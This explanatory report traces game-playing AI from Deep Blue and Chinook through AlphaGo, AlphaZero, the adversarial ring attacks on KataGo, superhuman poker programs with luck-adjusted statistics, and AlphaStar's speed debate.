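Very little of Deep Blue or Chinook was useful for another task. Deep Blue's chips generated chess moves and scored chess positions. Chinook's databases and its eight million patterns were useless even for chess, which is played on the same board. A programmer could reuse the search method for a new game but had to code the game's rules and write a new evaluation function, and usually a new opening book.

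The method also depends on conditions that few practical problems meet. A program needs to know the current position and the exact rules for what each action will lead to. It also needs a clear measure of success and a good enough way to score unfinished sequences of actions. A doctor or a manager who tried to search ahead would have to guess most of the outcomes. When Schaeffer's team solved checkers, he said that "the world is not going to be revolutionized" by it, according to Live Science's *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers*.

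He thought the approach mattered more. Schaeffer and colleagues point to search techniques used in optimisation, planning and bioinformatics, where the rules and goals are often precise enough for search. A bioinformatics company used their work on fast access to very large data sets during a parallel search. IBM's *Deep Blue* credits the machine's upgrades with better training tools for chess players, and links the number of strong players from India to the wider availability of computerised training.

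The evaluation function remained the main obstacle to using search more widely. Programmers could write a usable one for chess because adding up the value of each side's pieces already gives a fairly good idea of who is winning. In Go, where the stones are all alike and their value depends on the whole board, nobody had written one good enough for a program to challenge the best players.

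## How self-play produced superhuman Go

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Stones don't move, but a player can capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, using an evaluation function it had learned rather than one that people had written. Its successors trained without human games and became much stronger. Researchers later trained a program that loses to amateurs but beats one of the strongest Go programs almost every time.

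### Why alpha-beta search was not enough

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess (Silver, Huang and colleagues, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). To look 12 moves ahead in chess, alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering has to score about 3.7 billion positions, which would have taken Deep Blue 18 seconds. The same search in Go covers 490 trillion positions, which would take four weeks at Deep Blue's speed.

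Go programs also lacked a good evaluation function, a problem faster computers would not have solved. A group of stones may be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on whether the opponent can eventually capture it, and nobody managed to turn strong players' judgement of this into a rule.

A finished game of Go is much easier to score than one in progress. From 2006, programmers therefore had programs play out the rest of the game many times with quick, partly random moves and average the results. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, runs more playouts for moves that have done well so far. It brought programs up to strong amateur level. On the Elo scale in the AlphaGo paper, GNU Go, which used older search methods, was rated 431, and the best Monte Carlo program, Crazy Stone, was rated 1929. The European champion, Fan Hui, was rated 2908.

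### TD-Gammon

Backgammon programmers had met a similar obstacle. A player's turn can begin with any of 21 dice combinations, each allowing about 20 moves, so searching far ahead is impractical. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. The network estimated the outcome of each position it could move to and chose the move with the best estimate. After each move, training adjusted the network's weights to bring its previous estimate closer to the new one or, at the end of the game, to the actual result.

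The network began by moving at random, and its first games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves. After 200,000 games, a version given only the raw position played about as well as Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Later versions also received some hand-made features and played better still. TD-Gammon 2.1 nearly matched the former world champion Bill Robertie, losing to him by a single point over 40 games. Experts changed how they played several opening rolls after seeing its analysis.

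Tesauro doubted that the method would carry over easily to games without dice. Dice force a program into a wide variety of positions. Without them, a program playing itself might reach only a narrow range and settle on a terrible strategy that happened to work against itself. This had already happened in checkers and Go, and he suggested adding some other source of randomness.

### AlphaGo's networks and search

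AlphaGo used a policy network to suggest moves and a second neural network to judge positions. The policy network assigned a probability to every legal move. DeepMind first trained it on about 30 million positions from internet games between strong players, and it predicted the human's move 57 percent of the time, compared with a previous record of 44 percent. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 percent of games against Pachi, a Monte Carlo program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

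The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorised their results, because successive positions differ by only one stone but share the same winner. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind therefore generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each, after which the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

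Tree search combined the networks. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position that the search has not yet expanded. In every position on the way, it takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average evaluation from earlier simulations that included move a, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P(a) is the probability that the policy network assigns to move a. N is the number of simulations that have chosen any move from this position, and n(a) is the number that chose move a. The constant c controls how much the search explores, and was set to 5 in the match against Fan Hui.

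Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position with two sensible moves. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 75 simulations and an average of 0.30. Move B has a probability of 0.4, 25 simulations and an average of 0.10. A scores 0.30 + 5 × 0.6 × 10/76, or 0.69, and B scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.4 × 10/26, or 0.87. The next simulation goes to B because it has had fewer simulations, even though A has the higher average. If B's average stayed at 0.10, B would receive nine simulations in a row before the search returned to A.

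At the end of each simulation, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout, then updated Q and the counts along the path. When its time ran out, it played the move it had simulated most often. The search still relied on the original policy network, trained only on human games. That network worked better here than the stronger self-play version, perhaps because humans consider a wider range of good moves.

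### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, the first time a program had defeated a professional in a full game without a handicap. The two also played five informal games with less thinking time, and Fan Hui won two of them. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in the formal match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

An improved version of AlphaGo with larger networks played Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016 and won 4–1. The American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) reports that AlphaGo had a strong position in the fourth game until Lee's brilliant 78th move, after which it made a mistake. DeepMind's David Silver said afterwards that the program had put the chance of a human playing that move at one in 10,000, according to IEEE Spectrum's *AlphaGo Wins Final Game In Match Against Champion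 Go Player*. Under the selection formula, such a low probability would make the bonus for exploring the move tiny, so the search had probably spent little effort on it before Lee played it.

Two equally strong players would finish a five-game match 4–1 or 5–0, in either direction, three times out of eight. Janjevic (2016) reports in *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee* that Lee thought humans could still challenge the program. The next version, AlphaGo Master, left much less doubt that it was stronger than human players, winning all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017. AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie 3–0 that year, according to a timeline from the University of Alberta.

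### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that produces both the move probabilities p and the value v. It starts with random weights, and training repeats the following steps:

1. The program plays 25,000 games against itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move. For every position it stores π, the share of simulations that each move received, and z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
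2. Training adjusts the weights so that p comes closer to π and v comes closer to z.
3. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55 percent.

Step 2 reduces a quantity called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. If v is 0.2 and the player wins, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term, summed over all moves, penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. If the search gave two moves 80 and 20 percent of its simulations and the network gave them 50 percent each, the term is 0.69. It falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the network's probabilities match the search's. The last term, where θ stands for the network's weights and k is a small constant, keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games.

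The loop works because search usually finds better moves than the network would choose on its own. A network that imitates the search therefore improves, and a better network makes the next search stronger. AlphaGo Zero also used the kind of randomness that Tesauro had recommended. For the first 30 moves of each training game, it chose moves at random, weighted by how many simulations each had received. It also added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search.

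AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million training games in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days it beat that version 100–0, using 4 of Google's AI chips to its opponent's 48. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. In a tournament among programs, it was rated 5185, ahead of Master at 4858 and the Lee version at 3739. Without search, the same network was rated only 3055, so its superiority depended on both the network and the search.

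DeepMind also trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and came to prefer some new ones. It was late to understand ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. It still relied on some human input, since DeepMind supplied the rules, the scoring system, the board's grid structure and the fact that rotating a position doesn't change its value.

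### One algorithm and three networks

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. AlphaZero dropped the features specific to Go, such as the use of rotated positions, and allowed for draws. It used the same network design and settings for all three games, except that it scaled the exploration noise to the usual number of legal moves in each.

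DeepMind used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. Each copy started from random weights and was given the rules and a suitable way to represent the board and moves. *Learning to Play* points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. AlphaZero therefore did not show transfer, in which training on one task improves performance on another. A later section discusses whether sharing an algorithm is enough to make the three players one system.

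| Game | Opponent | Training time to overtake a leading program | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, 2016 champion version | 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| Shogi | Elmo, 2017 champion | under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days' training | 8 hours (to overtake the Lee version) | 60 wins, 40 losses |

The training times are short partly because AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's chips. In chess it scored 64 points out of 100 against Stockfish, a lead of about 100 Elo points, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Its developers no longer had to write an evaluation function for each game, but they still needed exact rules, a clear result and an enormous supply of simulated games.

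### Beating KataGo by playing badly

KataGo, released in 2019, is a free Go program trained by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a copy of KataGo with fixed weights and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could feed any position to that network but could not read its weights. They started the adversary against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

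The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo used no search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick with a simple rule about when KataGo may pass, and repeated the training.

The second adversary exploits a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. With no search, KataGo lost all 1,048 test games against this adversary. With 4,096 simulations a move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate it is much stronger than the best humans, it lost 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. Even with ten million simulations a move,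 which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer, it lost 72 percent of 50 games.

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, yet it scores 97.3 percent against KataGo, which is far stronger than any professional. Elo ratings cannot represent both results because they place all players on a single scale, where that score would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo.

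People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. Pelrine even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used the trick against several leading Go programs. These results don't show that a casual player could use it reliably.

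### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set a small share of its training games to start from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns to improve over nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points more directly.

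| Defence | Simulations per move | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2023 network) | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

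All the attacks in the table use some form of the ring. The variants look similar to humans and are about equally easy for them to stop, but a defence against one often fails against another. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network. An attacker that induced it to give away two stones needlessly won 91 percent of games at 512 simulations a move, although the attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

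The defences did make attacks harder. Against the nine-round defender, an attacker trained from an early starting point won 81 percent of games at 512 simulations but only 4 percent at 4,096. Wang and colleagues think that with much more training of this kind, a successful attack could plausibly take too much compute to find.

The vision transformer's defeat counts against Wu's suggestion that the convolutional design caused the problem. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since a program that only faces its own style of play may never learn to judge positions it would not create. Tesauro worried about the same thing in 1995. AlphaGo Zero's random noise evidently doesn't remove the danger, because Wang and colleagues cite a separate attack that won 65 percent of games against a replica of AlphaZero running 800 simulations a move.

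### What "superhuman" means after the attacks

KataGo is superhuman against people who try to win by playing good Go, but some people who have studied its weakness beat it. A claim of superhuman performance therefore needs to state whether opponents may study the program first. This condition was already in dispute when Kasparov asked for Deep Blue's earlier games.

One defence of the stronger claim is that the contest is unfair, because the adversary trained on an enormous number of games against an opponent that could not adapt, using about 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo's own training. A human who lost to the ring trick once would learn to avoid it. But learning from a defeat is part of human skill, and KataGo cannot do it while its weights stay fixed. Novices can also learn to stop the trick from a short explanation, whereas KataGo still lost to variants of it after more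 than a year of training on ring positions.

The attacks also weaken the evidence from ordinary matches. Professionals and enthusiasts had played against KataGo and analysed games with it for about three years, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. A program can therefore go a long time without losing to humans and still have a flaw that they can exploit. A better measure of such flaws would be exploitability, the amount a strategy would lose to the best possible reply. Nobody can calculate it for Go, which has roughly 10^172 possible positions, so a successful adversary gives only a lower bound.

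In 2026 researchers still treat KataGo as a standard of strong play. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's predictions of who will control each point to measure the tension in a position. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat, uses KataGo version 1.18.2 as the opponent that agents must beat from favourable positions. The newest network Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how well KataGo's current networks would resist attack.

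## How poker programs beat professionals and how luck was removed from the result

In poker, unlike in chess and Go, each player holds cards that the others can't see, so a program can't simply search for the best move from the position on the table. Between 2015 and 2019, programs nearly solved one form of poker and beat professionals at two others. Luck made the matches hard to interpret, because the better player can still be behind after tens of thousands of hands.

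All these programs played Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in three stages. In each of four betting rounds, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the last bet) or raise. Limit poker fixes the size of the bets, while no-limit poker lets players bet all their chips.

### Why good players bluff

Suppose the pot holds $100, and after the last card a player bets $100 with either the best hand or a worthless one. The opponent can risk $100 to win $200, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. If the player bluffs less often than that, the opponent should always fold, and the good hands win only the $100 already in the pot. If more often, the opponent should always call, and every bluff loses $100. Good players therefore have to mix their actions at random, because the value of an action depends on how often they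 take it, as Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time. The exploitability of a strategy is how much more it loses to the best possible reply than an equilibrium strategy would. If a player chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25 points a game. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1.

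Both of these flawed strategies break even against an equilibrium player, so Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) warn in *DeepStack* that results between two players are a poor guide to exploitability.

### Learning from regret

Regret matching is a simple way to approach an equilibrium. After each round, the program takes what each move would have scored, subtracts the average score of the strategy it was using, and adds the difference to that move's total regret. In the next round, it chooses moves in proportion to their positive regrets, or at random if no regret is positive.

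| Round | Chance of rock, paper, scissors | Opponent's move | Average score | Total regrets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Rock | 0 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | −1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | Paper | −2/3 | 5/3, 5/3, 5/3 |

After round 1, only paper has positive regret, so the program plays paper in round 2 and loses to scissors. Rock would have scored 1 instead of −1, so its regret rises by 2. Scissors would have tied, so its regret rises by 1. In round 3, the program is therefore twice as likely to play rock as paper. The opponent plays paper, which makes the three regrets equal, so the program goes back to choosing each move with equal probability.

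Because the strategy swings so much, the program keeps the average of its strategies over all rounds. Here the average is 33 percent rock, 56 percent paper and 11 percent scissors, which still has an exploitability of 0.22. As two copies keep playing each other, their average regrets approach zero and their average strategies approach the equilibrium.

Counterfactual regret minimisation extends this to games with many decisions. The program plays against itself and keeps separate regrets for each combination of private cards, shared cards and betting so far. In the version Brown and Sandholm describe, one copy tries every action at each of its decisions, while the other picks actions at random from its current strategy. The program then works back from the end of the hand and updates the first copy's regrets at each decision. "Counterfactual" refers to what a player would expect to win if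 it reached a given decision with a given hand.

### From limit to no-limit poker

Two-player limit hold'em has about 10^13 decision points, few enough for an improved version of this method to cover the whole game. The program Cepheus essentially solved it in 2015. Researchers can calculate exploitability for this game, so they didn't need a match against people to show that Cepheus was nearly perfect.

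Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10^160 decision points. Earlier programs solved a simplified game that grouped similar hands together and rounded bets, treating $101 as $100, for example. This left serious flaws in their strategies. Moravčík and colleagues report that four such programs could each lose more than 3,000 mbb a hand to an opponent who knew their strategies. An mbb is a thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand. Always folding would lose only 750 mbb a hand, and professionals consider a 50 mbb margin sizable.

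DeepStack and Libratus reduced these flaws by calculating during play. DeepStack calculates a new strategy at each decision and uses neural networks, trained on millions of random poker situations, to estimate the value of later rounds. Libratus uses a ready-made strategy for the first two betting rounds and usually calculates a more detailed one from the third. A program that searched for weaknesses in DeepStack found none and lost at least 350 mbb a hand to it, but a more thorough search might have found some.

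Pluribus extended this approach to six players. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) tested it against five professionals at a time and also had one professional play against five copies of it.

| Program and match | Human opponents | Hands | Program's margin, mbb per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, two players, 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 486 ± 40, adjusted for luck |
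| Libratus, two players, 2017 | 4 specialists | 120,000 | 147 |
| Pluribus with five humans, 2019 | 13 professionals | 10,000 | 48 ± 49, adjusted for luck |
| Five copies of Pluribus with one human, 2019 | 2 professionals | 10,000 | 33 ± 29, adjusted for luck |

The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. For Libratus, Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, which means luck alone would produce such a result about once in 5,000 matches. The calculation treats the hands as independent, although both sides adapted during the match.

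### Why a few thousand hands prove little

In simulated no-limit matches by Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds, or 13,000 mbb. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of hands n:

95 percent margin of error = 1.96 × 13,000 / √n.

Professionals consider 50 mbb a sizable advantage, but the margin of error after 3,000 hands is 465 mbb. Reducing it to 50 mbb takes about 260,000 hands. Pluribus's opponents played about 180 hands an hour with four tables open, so one person would need more than 1,400 hours to play that many.

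Luck also obscured the results of DeepStack's matches. Eleven professionals completed 3,000 hands each, and three of them finished ahead in chips. Without adjusting for luck, DeepStack's lead was statistically significant against only four of the eleven. In 2015, four professionals beat an earlier program, Claudico, by 91 thousandths of a big blind a hand, but even 80,000 hands were too few to establish with statistical significance which side was better. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Upping the Ante*, this led the organisers to make the match against Libratus 50 percent longer.

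### Mirrored hands and AIVAT

One way to reduce the effect of luck is to deal the same cards twice with the sides reversed. Carnegie Mellon University did this by splitting the four professionals who played Libratus into pairs. If Libratus held two aces against Player A's weak hand, Player B would hold the aces against Libratus's weak hand. One member of each pair played on the casino floor and the other in a separate room. Mirrored hands balance the luck of the deal, but a player can still happen to bluff at the right moment.

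AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues developed, also corrects for the program's own random choices. Suppose the last card has a one in five chance of being a heart, which would make the program's position worth $300, while any other card would make it worth −$50. Before the card appears, the position is worth 0.2 × 300 − 0.8 × 50, or $20. AIVAT subtracts $280 from the program's result for good luck if a heart comes, and adds $70 for bad luck if it doesn't. These corrections average zero even if the estimated values are wrong, so they don't favour either side in the long run, although poor estimates remove less luck.

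AIVAT also averages over all the hands the program could have held, since the program's strategy for each is known. AIVAT can't correct for the humans' random choices, because nobody knows their probabilities. In simulations by Burch and colleagues, it reduced the standard deviation from about 13 big blinds to 4, which would cut the 260,000 hands to roughly 25,000. For DeepStack, it changed the estimated margin only from 492 to 486 mbb but narrowed the uncertainty from ±220 to ±40. With this correction, DeepStack's lead was statistically significant against ten of the eleven players.

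The AIVAT adjustment mattered more for Pluribus, which lost chips to the five humans. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) puts the unadjusted result at −70 mbb a hand, with a standard error of 88. The adjusted result is +48, with a standard error of 25. The two results are compatible because the unadjusted one is so uncertain, but the claim that Pluribus won this match depends entirely on the adjustment.

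Kim and Sandholm also show how someone could abuse the method by choosing the estimated values after seeing the hands. With one such choice, all 14 players in the Pluribus data appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb a hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. Other choices could produce apparent proof that any player had won or lost. Kim and Sandholm accept the original Pluribus result but conclude that researchers must fix the values before the match.

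Facebook AI, which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon, reported that professionals considered its margin decisive. The statistical evidence is less decisive. Although Brown and Sandholm's one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.028, the usual two-sided 95 percent confidence interval just includes zero. The matches with one human support the claim that Pluribus was better. For these matches, a copy of Pluribus replayed each hand in the human's seat, and Brown and Sandholm subtracted its result from the human's. The two professionals together lost by a statistically significant margin, although the result against one of them, Chris Ferguson, was not significant on its own.

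### Stacks, pay and opponents

All three no-limit programs played with stacks that reset to the same size after every hand, 200 big blinds for DeepStack and Libratus and 100 for Pluribus. Resetting the stacks made the hands comparable and stopped an early win from affecting later hands. It also meant the matches did not test how well the programs handle the changing stacks of an ordinary game or tournament.

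The players also needed a reason to try. DeepStack's developers offered 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars to the three best performers among those who completed 3,000 hands. Players who had fallen far behind had little financial reason to continue, and 22 of the 33 did not finish. The Libratus match had a prize pool of $200,000. Each professional was guaranteed $20,000, and the other $120,000 was divided according to how far each finished ahead of the worst performer. Players at Pluribus's five-human tables earned between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand, depending on their luck-adjusted results. They knew one another only by aliases and had agreed not to collude.

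The choice of opponents probably explains much of the difference between DeepStack's margin and Libratus's. DeepStack's opponents described themselves as professionals, but Brown and Sandholm object that they didn't specialise in two-player no-limit poker. The four who faced Libratus did, so its smaller margin is better evidence of superhuman play. Each night, Libratus also worked out better responses to up to three of the bet sizes its opponents had been using, so a weakness they found one day might be gone the next.

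### Two players and six

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average if the players take turns in each seat. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, calls this the strategy's most appealing property. If the first seat is worth v to a player at equilibrium, the second is worth −v. An equilibrium player averages at least these amounts against any opponent, and so at least zero across the two seats. DeepStack and Libratus only approximate an equilibrium, so they could lose a little. An equilibrium strategy also doesn't necessarily win by much. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it only ties on average with someone who always plays rock.

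A simple game shows why the guarantee fails with more than two players. Three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them $1. If everyone chooses at random, the game is in equilibrium and each player breaks even on average. But if two players always choose heads, a third who chooses at random pays $2 half the time and so loses an average of $1 a round. The third player could avoid this loss by switching to heads, but if the other two secretly agree on a new choice each round, no strategy can avoid it.

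In six-player poker, two opponents can hurt a third without meaning to, so "superhuman" is a weaker claim for Pluribus than for Cepheus. It means that Pluribus made a profit on average against professionals like those it faced, under rules that banned collusion.

### Fog of War chess and Stratego

Two players at a hold'em table can hold about 1.6 million combinations of private cards, so a program can consider them all. In Fog of War chess, a program can face 10^18 positions if it tries to account for everything the players might believe about each other's beliefs. Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, ignores most of them. It lists the positions that fit what it has observed, usually fewer than a million, and samples a few hundred. It then builds a tree of continuations, uses regret minimisation to approximate an equilibrium, and extends the tree along likely lines of play. Stockfish scores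 the positions at the ends of the branches as if both players could see the whole board. These shortcuts aren't always sound, so Obscuro isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium, even against a single opponent.

Obscuro first played weaker humans and won by 97 games to 3. Zhang and Sandholm excluded another 17 games from that series because of disconnections, players who left early or deliberate losses. If all 17 had counted as losses for Obscuro, it would still have won 83 percent. Obscuro then won 16–4 against the top-ranked player, who could study the first ten games overnight.

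Obscuro chooses at random among no more than three moves. This version scored 70 percent against one that could randomize more freely. Brown and Sandholm found that dropping unlikely actions helps against programs that don't adapt, but makes a strategy more predictable and so easier to exploit. So although the 70 percent score seems to count against the need for randomness, a human with more than 20 games to study might find Obscuro predictable enough to exploit.

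Stratego has far too many hidden arrangements to list. The earlier program DeepNash learned to play without searching during games and reached the top three on the Gravon website, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Ataraxos adds a neural network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The program samples several possible arrangements, plays out candidate moves in each, and adjusts its strategy towards the moves that do well. Sokota and colleagues made large changes to Ataraxos's strategy early in training and smaller ones later, with matching restraints to keep self-play from cycling between strategies, as it can in rock-paper-scissors.

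Ataraxos won 15 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, drew four and lost one. That record would have a p-value below 0.00026 if the games were independent, but they weren't, because Niemeijer could adapt to Ataraxos. This probably made the test harder for the program, and former world champion Vincent de Boer considered it a large handicap. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

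Neither program's results measure exploitability, so either could have an undiscovered flaw like KataGo's. Sokota and colleagues also used their methods to build leading programs for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. They expect the approach to work for many practical decisions with hidden information, as long as someone can build a fast and accurate simulator.

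## What speed, interface and restricted rules did to the StarCraft and Dota results

In chess, Go and poker, players take turns, so hand speed makes little difference. In a real-time video game, everyone acts at once, and play continues while they think. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professionals at one such game, StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five beat professionals at another, Dota 2. Critics objected that the programs could see more than a human player and click faster and more precisely, and that OpenAI Five played a simplified version of Dota 2.

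StarCraft II players start with a few workers, gather resources, build an army and try to destroy the opponent's buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions. Enemy units stay hidden unless the player has units close enough to see them. The screen shows only part of the map, so players must keep moving their view, called the camera.

Players distinguish "macro" (running the economy and planning) from "micro" (controlling units in a fight). A player with good micro can beat a larger army, for example by pulling back each damaged unit just before it dies. Humans need fast, exact clicking to do this, but a program that sends commands directly to the game doesn't need to move a mouse. The usual measure of speed is actions per minute (APM), the number of commands a player gives each minute.

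### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar is a neural network that receives a list of units and their properties instead of a picture. It has about 10^26 possible commands at each step, so a network that began with random moves would almost never find a good plan. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues therefore first trained it to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). Imitation alone put it above 84 percent of ranked players. In a smaller experiment, agents trained without human games reached an Elo rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for agents that used them throughout training. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, had done better without human games.

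Self-play in StarCraft can also cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with a new strategy beating the latest one but losing to an older one. DeepMind therefore kept old versions in a league and trained new agents against them. It trained the main agents to beat every opponent and matched them more often with those that gave them trouble. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, its chance of being matched with that opponent is proportional to (1 − x)^p, where p is a positive number. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats in half of their games would come up 25 times as often as one it beats in 90% of them.

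During training, other agents, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. An adversary later did the same to KataGo, but after its training had ended. In the smaller experiment, adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

### Ten wins and one loss

In December 2018 an early version of AlphaStar won all five of its games against Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, and all five against Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa. All ten games used one map and one of StarCraft's three races, Protoss, which is MaNa's speciality but not TLO's. AlphaStar could see every visible unit on the map without moving a camera.

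In *AlphaStar* (2019), its January announcement of these results, DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. AlphaStar took an average of 350 milliseconds to respond to what it observed. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days later, DeepMind added that TLO's keyboard habits had inflated his figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

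On the day of the announcement, MaNa beat a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), he scouted carefully and built an army that overpowered the program's favourite unit. A reader objected to the headline, arguing that the score was 10–0 with the whole-map view and 0–1 with the camera.

MaNa's single win over the camera version of AlphaStar is weak evidence about the camera's effect. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, points out that this version had trained for only half as long as the agents that beat MaNa. Agents with that shorter training had lost 94 percent of their games against the agents that beat him. MaNa may also have found a weakness that the earlier agents shared, since he won by exploiting an obvious failure to manage units sensibly.

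### Why average speed misleads

Suppose two players each give 2,000 commands in a ten-minute game that is decided by one minute of fighting. One player gives them at a steady pace, while the other saves commands for the fighting.

| Player | Average APM | APM in the decisive minute | APM in the other nine minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Concentrated | 200 | 600 | 156 |

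In five seconds of fighting, the steady player gives about 17 commands and the other gives 50. Although both have the same average command rate, the second player can direct three times as many units separately.

The comparison gets worse if some commands do nothing. Korzekwa added pointless commands to his own play, which raised his average from 50 to 130 actions per minute (APM) with no obvious effect on how well he played. Professionals give such commands too. In his second game against AlphaStar, MaNa's fastest five seconds averaged 615 APM, but he was mostly switching back and forth between his workers and his main building early in the game. AlphaStar peaked at 495 APM during the fight that probably won it the game.

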